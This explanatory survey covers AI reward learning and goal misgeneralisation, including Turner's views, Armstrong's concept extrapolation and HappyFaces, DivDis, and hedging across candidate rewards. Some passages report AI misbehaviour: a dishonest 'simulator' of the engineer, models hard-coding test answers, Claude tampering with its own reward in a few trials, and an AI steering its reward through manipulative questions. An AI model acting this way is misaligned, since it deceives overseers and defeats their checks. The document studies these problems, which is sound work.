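If the engineer is always right in training, an honest AI that knows enough to answer correctly earns the same rewards as the simulator. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method with no preference among equally capable agents may then produce the simulator, as long as the engineer would make mistakes somewhere outside training. If the engineer makes mistakes in training, and the AI can learn to predict them, every agent that earns the highest possible reward is a simulator.

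This is the opposite of what happened in CoinRun, where more varied levels brought the agent closer to the intended goal. Harder code would separate honesty from simulation, but wherever the engineer misjudged it, simulation would earn the higher reward. More varied examples are safe only if the evaluator can judge them correctly. Otherwise, designers need a training method that favours honest agents for some reason other than their rewards. The proof even makes the designers' task easier by assuming that they and the AI divide the world into the same variables.

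### Language models that have read about reward

Turner partly changed position in a later essay. In 2022, Turner had assumed that a system early in training wouldn't know about reward, so training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. But a language model is trained on a great deal of text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins. That text includes claims that clever AIs always chase reward, and the model might come to imitate that description. Turner therefore now considers reward optimisers more likely, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one by accident.

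Language models often engage in "reward hacking", and many people think this shows that the prediction has already failed. For example, a model asked to write a working function may instead write one that contains the expected answers to the tests. Turner calls this *specification gaming* and distinguishes it from trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake. It also differs from goal misgeneralisation, because a model that cheats on the tests scores well on the reward it was trained on, whereas the CoinRun agent scored badly. If such tricks earned rewards in training, "make the tests pass" fitted the data better than "write working code" did.

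Turner's evidence about reward optimisation itself comes from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step towards modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that Claude didn't take reward at every opportunity. It is weaker evidence about Claude's motives, because a model that wanted reward but expected tampering to backfire would also have left the function alone.

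A model's written reasoning doesn't settle what it pursues either. Turner notes that a model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about AIs. It may also be pursuing reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake. Turner says we don't know how to test reliably which of these motives is at work, but would consider the prediction refuted if, after standard training, a system chose reward without task completion over task completion without reward more than 70 per cent of the time, across diverse tasks, and tried to influence the reward signal itself.

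OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests something close to the worry about imitation. Researchers gave a model extra training on documents that portray misaligned AI. The model then behaved worse in situations resembling the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. In more realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents had portrayed aligned or misaligned AI. OpenAI describes these as early negative results. They cover one model and measure alignment in general, so they weaken the worry about reward-seeking only a little.

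### Predicting the next choice from the earlier ones

Even when an observer knows exactly what an agent is trying to maximise, the agent's past behaviour may not reveal what it will do in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an observer can predict. They assume that the agent has an internal model of cause and effect, that it chooses the best action according to that model, and that the model correctly predicts the results of the agent's actions in the training environment. They call this last condition "grounding", though it concerns the agent's beliefs and not the link between its reward and the designers' intentions.

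One of their examples is an AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, so that as many patients as possible recover. Hospitals now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug that gives them all healthy blood pressure. In training, only 40 per cent of patients had healthy blood pressure.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy blood pressure, recovered | 20% | 40% |
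| Healthy blood pressure, did not recover | 20% | 0% |
| Unhealthy blood pressure | 60% | 60% |
| Recovery rates the AI could expect with the second drug | 20–80% | 40–100% |

The training data don't show how the last 60 per cent would respond to either treatment if their blood pressure were healthy. The AI could predict that all of them would recover, or that none would. Its predictions could therefore range from A beating B by 40 percentage points to B beating A by 80. Both extremes fit the training data, so an observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

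Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a choice. In the simplest case, where the outcome $Y$ is 1 or 0 and the change sets some variable to the value $z$, the agent is certain to avoid action $d^*$ if and only if some other action $d$ satisfies

$$P_d(Y=1, z) > P_{d^*}(Y=1, z) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z).$$

The left side is the worst result the agent could expect from $d$, and the right side is the best it could expect from $d^*$. If 90 per cent of the training patients had healthy blood pressure, and among them everyone recovered on B but only half did on A, the worst-case recovery rate for B would be 90 per cent and the best case for A would be 55 per cent, so the agent would certainly not choose A. Watching the agent in several environments can narrow the ranges further. But if the agent knows only that blood pressure will change, and not how, its past behaviour doesn't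 rule anything out.

So far the observer has known the agent's goal. Bellot and colleagues show that if the agent could have learned any goal, its behaviour in training places no limits on its choices elsewhere. Partial knowledge of the goal still allows some predictions. Suppose the AI has its own definition of recovery that covers at least 90 per cent of the patients the hospital counts as recovered. The AI could then favour A by up to 64 points instead of 40, and B by up to 82 instead of 80. To use these wider limits, an observer needs a reason to trust the 90 per cent figure, and the AI's choices don't provide one.

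The behaviour of similar agents after similar training may help predict which goal an agent will pursue. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that learn to pursue one object, or first one object and then another. It tries to predict which objects they will prefer in unfamiliar environments from their training history and from how they or similar agents behaved in training. An observer could not tell from the training runs of the agent that learned to reach yellow lines whether it would choose the yellow gem or the red line, but might be able to tell from what earlier agents chose after the same training.

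## Can a learner extrapolate to the intended reward from unlabelled data?

The agent that learned to reach yellow lines settled on one way of behaving during training, and its designers found out which only when they offered it a gem. A learner could instead keep several candidate rewards, notice when they disagree about a new situation, and ask its designers which one they meant. The new situation is unlabelled, but it shows which features can occur separately. Asking about it narrows the candidates, though it doesn't guarantee that the intended reward is among them.

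### When the signs of happiness come apart

Armstrong describes this approach in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. *Model splintering* happens when the features or concepts that define a goal break down or stop occurring together. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the old concept to the new situation, and Armstrong calls it *value extrapolation* when the concept is a reward or a value. Sometimes this is trivial, since a car painted a new colour is still a car. When physicists moved from Newton's theory to relativity, the concept of energy changed but had one clear successor. Temperature has at least two successors, a quantity in statistical physics and how hot the day feels.

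Happiness could splinter in many ways. People who are happy usually smile, say that they are happy, and have certain chemicals in their brains. But someone with frozen face muscles can be happy without smiling, and a simple program can print "I am happy" for ever. *Reward splintering for AI design* adds the harder case of people who can't form new memories. If we only wanted to describe the world, we could invent a new word for their condition. But if an AI that maximises happiness decides that these people lack "true happiness", it may sacrifice their wellbeing to other goals.

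A feature can splinter without causing trouble. Suppose an AI gets a reward whenever a customer clicks "I'm happy with that interaction", and later notices that the customers who click also smile. Its reward could now depend on either clicks or smiles, but as long as the two occur together, the same behaviour can do well under both. The ambiguity matters once smiling customers leave without filling in the survey and bored ones click at random.

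In Armstrong's main example, an AI is trained on photographs of smiling people with the word "happy" written across them and unsmiling people with "sad" written across them, and it gets its reward for the first kind. The AI then gains the ability to change the text, so it can write "happy" across an unsmiling face. Its training doesn't determine whether that deserves a reward.

Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, turned this example into a test called HappyFaces. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes labelled images in which the caption always matches the face, and unlabelled images that include all four combinations of face and caption. An algorithm has to produce one classifier that uses the face and another that uses the caption. Either could be the intended one, since the designers might have wanted a program that reads text.

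Even with only two features, four simple rules fit the labels:

| Image | Face | Caption | Either | Both | Labelled examples? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, "happy" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Smile, "sad" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| No smile, "happy" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| No smile, "sad" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

### Extrapolating a label and extrapolating a person

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an older proposal with a similar name, deals with a different problem. It suggests that a powerful AI should act on what people would want under better conditions. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky would say that Fred's *volition* is for box B, because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. For humanity as a whole, the AI would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were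 closer to the people they would like to be, and had spent longer growing up together. It would act where those wishes strongly agreed. Where they were too unpredictable or contradictory, a young AI would not guess, and might call a programmer or shut itself down.

Concept extrapolation uses labelled examples to work out what "happy" covers in new cases. Yudkowsky's procedure instead predicts what a person would want after learning and reflection, based on detailed knowledge of that person, possibly a complete readout of their brain. An AI would need some grounded concepts before it could begin this procedure, because it would have to identify people and their wishes. Yudkowsky treats grounding those concepts as a separate and harder problem than choosing what the AI should do. One of his examples is an AI trained to make people smile that ends up filling the solar system with tiny smiley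 faces.

The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main objections to the proposal, that it would be extremely difficult to implement and that people's values may not converge. It also reports that Yudkowsky considered the idea obsolete almost as soon as he published it.

The two kinds of extrapolation overlap when people haven't decided what a word covers. *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests using "meta-preferences", such as a preference for consistency or for respecting individuals, to settle whether someone who forms no new memories can be happy. Using meta-preferences idealises people's wishes a little, and more photographs of faces would not be a substitute for them.

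### Predictors that have to disagree

Aligned AI hasn't published its algorithm, so the clearest account of how to generate candidates comes from DivDis, an open method for classification that Lee, Yao and Finn introduced in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022). They begin with chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung, many of which also show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain and then fail on patients who haven't been treated yet. Training several classifiers independently doesn't help much, because they all tend to learn the same conspicuous feature.

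DivDis needs labelled data from the old setting and unlabelled data from the new one. Suppose the labelled photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, while the unlabelled ones include cows in the desert. A neural network processes each photograph and passes the result to several "heads", each of which makes its own prediction. Training adjusts the network to reduce the sum

$$\sum_i L(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, p).$$

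The term $L(f_i)$ is small when head $i$ predicts the known labels well, so every head has to fit the old data. The last term measures how far the proportions of head $i$'s answers on the new data, $p_i$, are from proportions $p$ that the designers choose. It discourages a head from calling every new animal a camel. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much each part matters.

The middle term makes the heads differ. It is the *mutual information* between two heads' answers on the unlabelled data, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

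$$I(f_i,f_j) = \sum_{y,y'} p_{ij}(y,y') \log \frac{p_{ij}(y,y')}{p_i(y)\,p_j(y')}.$$

Here $p_{ij}(y,y')$ is the probability that head $i$ answers $y$ and head $j$ answers $y'$ for the same image. If the answers are statistically independent, the mutual information is zero. Lee and colleagues chose this measure because rewarding disagreement could produce two heads that give opposite answers for every new image but rely on the same feature.

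A calculation shows why this measure works well on HappyFaces. If the four kinds of unlabelled image are equally common, the face and caption rules agree on half of them. Knowing one rule's answer then reveals nothing about the other's, so their mutual information is zero. The "either" and "both" rules share 0.12 bits, and every other pair of rules in the table shares 0.31. The loss therefore favours the two rules that a person would name, although nobody has specified faces or captions as features.

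But the mutual information doesn't change if one head reverses all its answers on the unlabelled images, so the loss is the same for a head that reads every caption correctly and one that reads them correctly on the labelled images but backwards on the unlabelled ones. This is the "grue" problem again. Only the network's tendency to treat similar images alike makes it less likely to learn the reversed rule.

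Once training ends, choosing one of DivDis's heads requires information that wasn't in either set of data. The usual method is to rank the unlabelled images by how much the heads disagree about them, have a person label the top few, and keep the head that gets the most right. In the example above, one labelled picture of a cow in the desert could be enough. Lee and colleagues also suggest highlighting the part of a labelled image that each head relies on and letting a person choose a head on that basis. This requires no new labels, but the person still has to know which part matters.

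### How well DivDis works

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis mostly with two heads and 16 extra labels. For several of their tests, they report worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the kind of example the classifier handles worst, such as waterbirds photographed over land.

| Test | DivDis | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, with background and bird type always matching in training (worst group) | 82.4% | 36.0% for independently trained networks with the same selection step |
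| Pairs of pictures, a digit and a vehicle, always matching in training | Over 75% | About 50% for existing methods, no better than guessing |
| Tumours in images from a new hospital | 90.4% | 86.7% for the best of five other methods |
| Celebrity photographs, tuned without group labels (worst group) | 55.0% | 40.6% for the best existing method |
| Celebrity photographs, tuned with group labels (worst group) | 55.0% | 81.1% for the best existing method |

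The waterbird result is strong evidence that the disagreement matters. Independently trained networks did badly even when a person helped to choose between them, because neither network had learned to recognise the birds reliably. With only four labels from the new setting, DivDis also beat two other methods that used 128. The celebrity photographs show that the gains are not uniform. An ordinary method can do far better when designers already know which groups to check.

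These tests all involve image classifiers. In each, the intended feature was visible in the image, and the researchers already knew which misleading feature was correlated with it.

### What the unlabelled data decide

The unlabelled data help to determine what the candidates are. In an example Armstrong gave on AXRP, a classifier is trained on images of two handwritten digits stacked vertically, either two zeros labelled "zero" or two ones labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any piece of either digit, such as the upper left curve of a zero, would also work as a feature. The useful split is between top and bottom if the unlabelled images put a zero above a one, but between left and right if they join the left half of a zero to the right half of a one.

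Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, used images pairing digits with vehicles to test how accuracy depends on the share of unlabelled images on which the intended rule and the misleading rule agree. DivDis did best when the rules agreed on half of the images. D-BAT, a rival method that trains predictors to disagree on every unlabelled image, did best when the rules never agreed. At other shares, each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy. If the two rules agree on all the unlabelled images, neither method can tell them apart.

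In HappyFaces, suppose only a fifth of the unlabelled images have mismatched captions. The face and caption rules then agree on 80 per cent of the images and share about 0.28 bits of information. The network could reduce the loss further by making one head respond to something irrelevant, such as the lighting. Designers could correct the mix if they knew how often the face and the caption disagreed, but they can't count those cases until they have identified both features.

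The result also depends on the network. Benoit and colleagues found that using the second-best combination of architecture and earlier training, instead of the best, reduced accuracy by up to 20 points. They could also choose unlabelled data on which one type of network learned the intended rule and another did no better than guessing, and other data that reversed the result. So the same labels and the same measure of disagreement can lead to different candidates with different networks. What counts as a different rule depends on how the network represents an image, much as simplicity depends on the programming language in Armstrong and Mindermann's work.

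### One human choice in CoinRun

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied the idea to an agent that acts, using the video game in which agents had learned to run to the end of the level and ignore the coin when it was somewhere else. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), uses unlabelled data and diversification, as DivDis does. It is proprietary, so other researchers can't examine how it generates its candidates, and the paper tests it only in this game.

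The ACE agent first trained on ordinary levels, with the coin at the right-hand end, and recorded which situations brought a reward. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, mostly moving right, and saved images from the first 50 steps. It received no information about rewards in these levels. ACE compared the new images with the old ones and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person looked at a high-scoring image for each candidate and chose the coin reward. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using its own estimate of the coin reward.

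Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE agent after the human choice | 71.70% |

The always-right baseline shows that an agent can pick up many coins by accident. The standard agent beat this baseline by only 3.63 percentage points, a gain that could come from avoiding monsters and holes. The ACE agent beat it by 16.20 points. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin.

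This is good evidence that the ACE agent was pursuing the coin, but it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. It may have estimated the coin reward inaccurately or lacked the skill to reach some coins, and the paper doesn't determine which. The paper also doesn't include an agent that had the same extra practice in the new levels while pursuing the right-hand end, so practice could account for part of the gain. That part is probably small, since the extra practice lasted only 100,000 steps, compared with 200 million in the original training.

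The percentages also can't be compared directly with those of Langosco and colleagues, who scored their agents differently. Armstrong and colleagues say that one of the original authors confirmed this and considered the new scoring reasonable.

### Where the missing information came from

The paper's abstract states that ACE "uses no new reward information in the new environment". This is true of the game's rewards, but the person who chose between the two images gave the agent information about its reward. The paper describes this choice as a single bit. A version of the agent that pursued both candidates without this choice got more coins than the standard agent, but fewer than the agent that received the choice.

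One bit is very little information. Langosco and colleagues had reduced the same mistake by adding about 2,000 levels in which the reward showed that the coin mattered. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also assumes that the reward is reliable in the levels that separate the goals, but acknowledges that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly those unusual cases. ACE needs somebody to recognise the right answer, which is often easier than writing a reward function that gives it.

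But one bit is only enough to choose between two candidates. Choosing among 1,000 would take about ten yes-or-no answers, and no finite number would be enough to choose among all the rewards that fit the original levels. So something else had already ruled out almost all of those rewards before the person answered.

ACE could separate the coin from the wall largely because of how the new levels were designed. The researchers knew that these were the features to separate, so they put coins in unusual places. If they had left the coin at the end and changed the colour of the wall, ACE might have offered a choice between reaching a wall of the old colour and reaching a wall of any colour. A person could have made that choice without giving the agent any reason to pursue the coin.

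The number of candidates was another assumption. Armstrong told AXRP that using only two classifiers for the captioned faces reflects "a human judgment of what features are important". The measure of difference is also an assumption, because DivDis and D-BAT can find different rules in the same data. All of these assumptions add specification that isn't in the original reward data, though it can come from general knowledge about how the world varies, which is easier to collect than labels.

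Armstrong and colleagues expect that an agent will eventually be able to choose between the candidates itself. Researchers can already choose among trained models without labels. According to *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025), they usually calculate a measure such as the model's confidence on the new data and assume that it correlates with accuracy.

*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly this assumption can fail. In one experiment, an image classifier adapted to blurred pictures by making its own predictions more confident. Across five runs that differed only in random seed, the final uncertainty scores were almost identical, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9 to 45.1 per cent. The run with the lowest uncertainty ranked fourth of the five in accuracy.

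Shamsi and colleagues responded by adapting several versions of the classifier, making them differ from one another and combining their predictions. This improved accuracy by about 1 to 4 per cent, depending on the test. The method makes the classifier less dependent on luck, but it doesn't show which version has the intended rule. A few well-chosen labels can identify that version, as they did for DivDis.

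Human answers also need to be treated with care. If an AI can predict how the wording of a question will affect which reward a person approves, it can choose its own reward by choosing what to ask. *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests training the AI to recognise manipulative questions from labelled examples, but notes that a capable enough AI could influence those labels too.

### Will the intended reward be among the candidates?

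Benoit and colleagues regard generating the candidates as the critical step, because a candidate that was never generated can't be chosen later. Their experiments assumed that somebody would always choose the best candidate available, yet the methods still failed when the unlabelled data or the network was unsuitable. They saw no meaningful improvement from using more than two candidates.

Lee and colleagues had a more encouraging result in a simple case, where they trained 20 heads to separate points on a plane with straight lines. The heads covered the whole range of lines that fitted the labels. But a reward function defined over everything an AI might do can vary in far more ways than a line on a plane, so 20 candidates, or even 20,000, could all miss the intended one.

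A language model might be a better source of candidates because it has read about many human purposes, but it may still miss the intended one. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tests something similar with programming tasks whose descriptions leave out necessary details. On average, the models' answers to the same task were 2.79 times as inconsistent as on the original tasks, which suggests that the models were exploring different readings. But on a large fraction of the tasks, a model settled on a single reading every time, giving no sign that the description was ambiguous. The models often missed the correct reading, and on one set of tasks they still missed it when researchers drew more answers. This problem was smaller where the descriptions included examples of inputs and outputs.

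*Diversify and Conquer* (2025) trains several heads with different biases and treats the images on which they disagree as ones that may not belong to any known category. An AI could similarly use disagreement among candidate reward functions to decide when to stop and ask about its reward. But if all the candidates share the same mistake, they won't disagree, and the AI will carry on without asking.

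Having too many candidates is also a problem. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong for AXRP, pointed out that the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a new length almost every day. Suppose you want a high bank balance. You could extend this wish by continuing to want a high balance, or by wanting a low one once the blockchain reaches a certain length. Every new block creates another such pair of opposite wishes.

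Armstrong sensibly replied that the learner should ignore sudden reversals unless something in your behaviour hints at one, but acknowledged that people use their own judgement to decide which changes are relevant. For example, the length of the blockchain doesn't matter to your bank balance, but switching off everybody's consciousness would matter enormously. A learner needs some of that judgement before it can produce a useful list, and unlabelled data don't supply it because they don't mark which changes are relevant.

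The videos of happy people raise a further difficulty because a smile is only a sign of happiness. In CoinRun, the coin is visible on the screen, so a function of the image can reward getting it. HappyFaces separates a smile from a caption, but both are patterns in a picture. Candidate reward functions that take only video as input can't include the intended one, as with the reward model whose input was only pixels, and adding fabricated videos to the unlabelled data wouldn't change that.

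Suppose instead that the AI also has a microphone in the room, and that its unlabelled data include cases where the video shows a smile while the microphone picks up crying. The AI could form one candidate reward that follows the video and another that uses both sources to estimate how the person feels. The second is closer to what the designers meant, though a clever enough fabrication could include fake audio too.

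Armstrong thinks that a good general model of the world would make the remaining step fairly easy. Such a model would already include people, their moods and the cameras that film them. "Videos of happy people" would still fit the training data best, but "happy people" would be a natural alternative, far simpler than anything about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If designers can rule out the rewards that concern only the videos, the next best candidate might be close to the intended one. Armstrong told AXRP that he strongly believes this but has "not proven this result."

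Extrapolating to the intended reward from unlabelled data remains a research aim. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) proposes a programme to look for rigorous solutions to three problems: recognising when a situation is new in a way that matters to people's values, finding the features that should decide what to do, and reaching a good decision. The CoinRun agent had help with the first two, since researchers chose the levels in which the goals diverged and a person chose the coin.

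## Can a learner act well without choosing between the candidate rewards?

In CoinRun, a person told the agent which of its two candidate rewards was right. Armstrong argued in January 2022 that an AI might act well without being told. Suppose the AI trained on videos of happy people lists both happy people ($R_1$) and videos of happy people ($R_2$) as candidates, and never finds out which one its designers meant. If it gives every candidate diminishing returns, so that each extra success counts for less than the one before, at some point it gains more by making people happy than by making more videos. It will then look after people, though it may also fill the universe with videos.

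Armstrong concluded that an AI able to produce the right candidate rewards would have solved the symbol grounding problem, at least in part. One reader replied that this was an argument that alignment doesn't require solving the problem. The reader has a point, since this AI never settles whether its goal is happy people or footage of them. It pursues both, so people do well only if its pursuit of footage leaves enough for them.

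### A robot with two squares to choose from

In *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), Armstrong shows how much depends on the diminishing returns. (Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once somebody tries to maximise it.) In his example, a robot can stay put or move one square left or right on each turn. One candidate reward gives it 1 for each turn on the left square, L, and the other gives it 1 for each turn on the right square, R. The square between them is worth nothing. The robot gives the first candidate a probability of 50.1 per cent and the second 49.9 per cent, and it can't learn any more.

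Staying on L earns an average of 0.501 per turn, staying on R earns 0.499, and walking between them wastes turns in the middle. So the robot goes to L and stays there forever, even though the candidate that rewards R has a 49.9 per cent chance of being right. Armstrong points out that someone who wanted the robot on R would have accepted this seemingly harsh rule before knowing which candidate would come out slightly ahead. Backing the likelier candidate gave each side an even chance of getting every turn, which is better than sharing the turns and losing some to walking.

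Now suppose that the $n$th turn on a square is worth only $1/(\log n + 1)$, using natural logarithms. The tenth turn is worth 0.30 and the millionth 0.07. If the robot also discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$, its best policy visits both squares infinitely often, whatever the discount factor and however unlikely one candidate is. To see why, suppose the robot stayed on L for ever after its $n$th turn there. Its remaining rewards would be worth at most

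$$\frac{p_L}{(1-\gamma)(\log n + 1)},$$

where $p_L$ is the probability of the first candidate. This amount shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, while the value of a trip to R stays the same until the robot makes one. Eventually the trip is worth more, and the same argument later sends the robot back to L.

A patient robot can visit R infinitely often and still visit it very rarely. If it considers the two candidate rewards almost equally likely, it leaves L after a few turns. But if it gives the second candidate only a 1 per cent chance, its first turn on R is worth 0.01, and a turn on L is worth more than that until $\log n$ reaches 98. The robot will therefore spend more than $10^{42}$ turns on L before it first visits R.

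### What a one per cent candidate gets

The same thing happens when an AI divides a stock of resources. Let $x$ be the share that goes to a candidate with a probability of 1 per cent, and let the rest go to a rival with 99 per cent. If $f$ describes how the returns grow with resources, the AI chooses $x$ to maximise

$$0.01\,f(x) + 0.99\,f(1-x).$$

| Returns, $f(x)$ | Share for the 1 per cent candidate |
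|---|---|
| $x$ (no diminishing) | Nothing |
| $\sqrt{x}$ | About 0.01% |
| $\log x$ | 1% |
| $-1/x$ | About 9% |

With logarithmic returns, each candidate's share equals its probability. With square-root returns, the shares are proportional to the squared probabilities, so the unlikely candidate gets $0.01^2/(0.01^2 + 0.99^2)$, or about one part in 10,000.

The share of resources for real people can fall further if making a person happy takes more resources than making a video of a happy person. Suppose it takes 1,000 times as many. With logarithmic returns, the share doesn't change, because $\log(x/1000)$ differs from $\log x$ only by a constant. With square-root returns, it falls by another factor of about 1,000.

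Armstrong encountered this problem in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*. In the example, an agent knows five things that people value and has a list of 1,000 others, of which people value 100, but it doesn't know which. Each item grows with the square root of what the agent invests in it, but some need 40 times as much investment to reach the same level. An agent that maximises the average of the things people value invests a fortieth as much in a harder item on the list as in an easier one, so the harder ones stay close to zero. Armstrong preferred to define value as the minimum of the things people care about. Once the list has 40 harder items, there is a 99 per cent chance that people care about at least one, and the agent raises everything together.

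Under some kinds of diminishing returns, an unlikely candidate gets nothing. With returns of $\log(1+x)$, where $x$ is now an amount and not a share, the 1 per cent candidate gets nothing until the AI has more than 98 units to divide. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for a model that gives several answers to a question and is scored, for each candidate reward, on its best answer. If each candidate accepts a different answer and all candidates are equally likely, the best policy gives every answer equally often. But if the model gives two answers at a time and three candidates, still accepting different answers, have probabilities of 60, 39 and 1 per cent, then by their formula the best policy never gives the answer that the third candidate accepts.

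### The prudent CoinRun agent

Armstrong and colleagues tested a simple form of hedging in CoinRun. Their "prudent" ACE agent had no human choice between its two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end, so it maximised their average. It got the coin in 65.42 per cent of the levels with randomly placed coins, compared with 59.13 per cent for the standard agent and 71.70 per cent for the ACE agent that had received the human choice. Hedging therefore achieved about half the improvement that the ACE agent achieved with the human choice.

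The conditions suited hedging unusually well. There were only two candidates, they had equal weight, and one of them was right. An agent could often satisfy both in the same level. The paper also defines each candidate so that it gives a reward only once, when the agent first gets the coin or first reaches the end of the level. After reaching the end, the agent has nothing more to gain there, which is an extreme form of diminishing returns. If the second candidate had rewarded every step spent at the end, an agent maximizing the average of the two might have stayed there.

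### When the intended reward is outnumbered or missing

One reader objected that Armstrong's 2022 argument might work with two hypotheses, but that a detailed model of the world allows exponentially many, which would leave the "happy humans" hypothesis with an exponentially small weight. Another reader replied that there would also be exponentially many variants of "happy humans", and that satisfying any of them might make people fairly happy.

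Both can be right, depending on how the variants differ. Suppose they differ in 20 yes-or-no details. If the details are irrelevant to happiness, such as the colour of the camera, they multiply the number of good and bad hypotheses equally, so the odds don't change. If all 20 have to be right for people to be happy, only about one variant in a million will make them happy. With logarithmic returns, that variant would get a millionth of the resources, which is more than 100,000 stars if the resources are our galaxy, but about 500 square kilometres if they are the Earth's surface.

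A simplicity prior makes this worse if the intended reward is complicated, since 20 extra bits in its description also reduce its weight to about a millionth of what it would otherwise be. Armstrong considers this the hardest part of the problem, because designers tend to write down candidates that are too simple. One commenter suggested building in a tendency to treat a smile as evidence of a valuable state of mind, which would raise the weight of $R_1$. Designers would have to specify that tendency as well, and the AI would have to model states of mind.

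Even a large weight may not protect the intended reward. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, points out that a candidate's weight sets the rate at which an AI will trade it against the others, but doesn't guarantee it any minimum score. If there are 100 equally likely candidates, each scored from 0 to 1, a plan that gives every candidate 0.9 averages 0.9, while a plan that gives 99 of them 1 and the last one 0 averages 0.99. An AI maximizing the average would choose the second plan, even though the last candidate might be the intended reward. Demski adds that a powerful search would look for such plans in unusual situations where many candidates happen to score very highly.

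Armstrong replied that this assumes value is roughly linear in resources, and that an AI which knew people lose a great deal when something essential disappears would avoid the second plan. Demski mentions an alternative with the same effect, which is to maximise the weighted product of the candidates' scores $u_i$, with their weights $w_i$ as exponents. Since

$$\log \prod_i u_i^{w_i} = \sum_i w_i \log u_i,$$

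this is the same as giving every candidate logarithmic returns. A score of zero for any candidate makes the whole product zero, so the AI will sacrifice none of them completely. But the same protection extends to every absurd candidate on the list.

No curve helps if the intended reward isn't on the list, because its weight is then zero. Armstrong answers that designers could define the intended reward as the output of a procedure that builds it from people's preferences, which would put it on the list by definition. But the procedure needs normative assumptions. A reader of Demski's essay proposed the weaker condition that whenever the intended reward would veto a plan, at least one candidate on the list must veto it too. This is easier to meet, but it helps only if the AI gives individual vetoes special weight, which an ordinary average does not.

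### Rewards that are cheap to satisfy

Armstrong also warns that an AI with many candidate rewards will put its effort into the ones that are easy to satisfy. Suppose one unit of resources can produce 1,000 videos of happy people or one happy person, and returns don't diminish. If each video and each person counts for 1, the AI will make only videos unless it is more than 99.9 per cent sure of $R_1$.

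The number depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Multiplying a single reward function by 1,000 doesn't change the best policy, so the choice of scale seemed harmless when we looked at rational agents. But when an AI adds candidates together, each one's scale determines how much it counts. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* gives an extreme example, a moral theory that doubles the value of the world with every additional person. Even if the theory has a one-in-a-billion chance of being right, about 30 more people make up for the low probability.

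Armstrong proposes rescaling every candidate reward before adding them. *Min-max* rescaling gives the worst available policy a score of 0 and the best a score of 1. In the example, using all the resources for videos then scores 1 under $R_2$, and using them all for people scores 1 under $R_1$, so the AI favours people as soon as $R_1$ is more than 50 per cent likely. The AI still devotes all the resources to one candidate, because rescaling changes the exchange rate between the rewards but doesn't make returns diminish.

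*Intertheoretic utility comparison* found no method that was best in every way. Min-max has the most convenient formal properties; for example, listing the same policy twice doesn't affect it. But a candidate with a very bad worst outcome loses influence over ordinary choices under min-max, because that outcome stretches the candidate's scale and shrinks every other difference. Mean-max sets the gap between a random policy and the best one to 1. Armstrong likes this method because it gives each candidate an equal chance to improve on random behaviour, but he admits in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* that "random policy" isn't well defined. The labelled videos can't settle which method to use, because they don't show how success under one candidate compares with success under another.

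### Rewards that oppose each other

Hedging works best when some option does fairly well under every candidate. Armstrong adds a square to the robot's world that is worth 0.7 per turn under the first candidate and 0.5 under the second. The average is about 0.60, higher than the 0.501 for staying on L, so the robot stays on the new square even with linear rewards. If the square is instead worth 1.5 under the first candidate and −0.1 under the second, the average is about 0.70, and the robot still stays there even though it loses reward under the second candidate.

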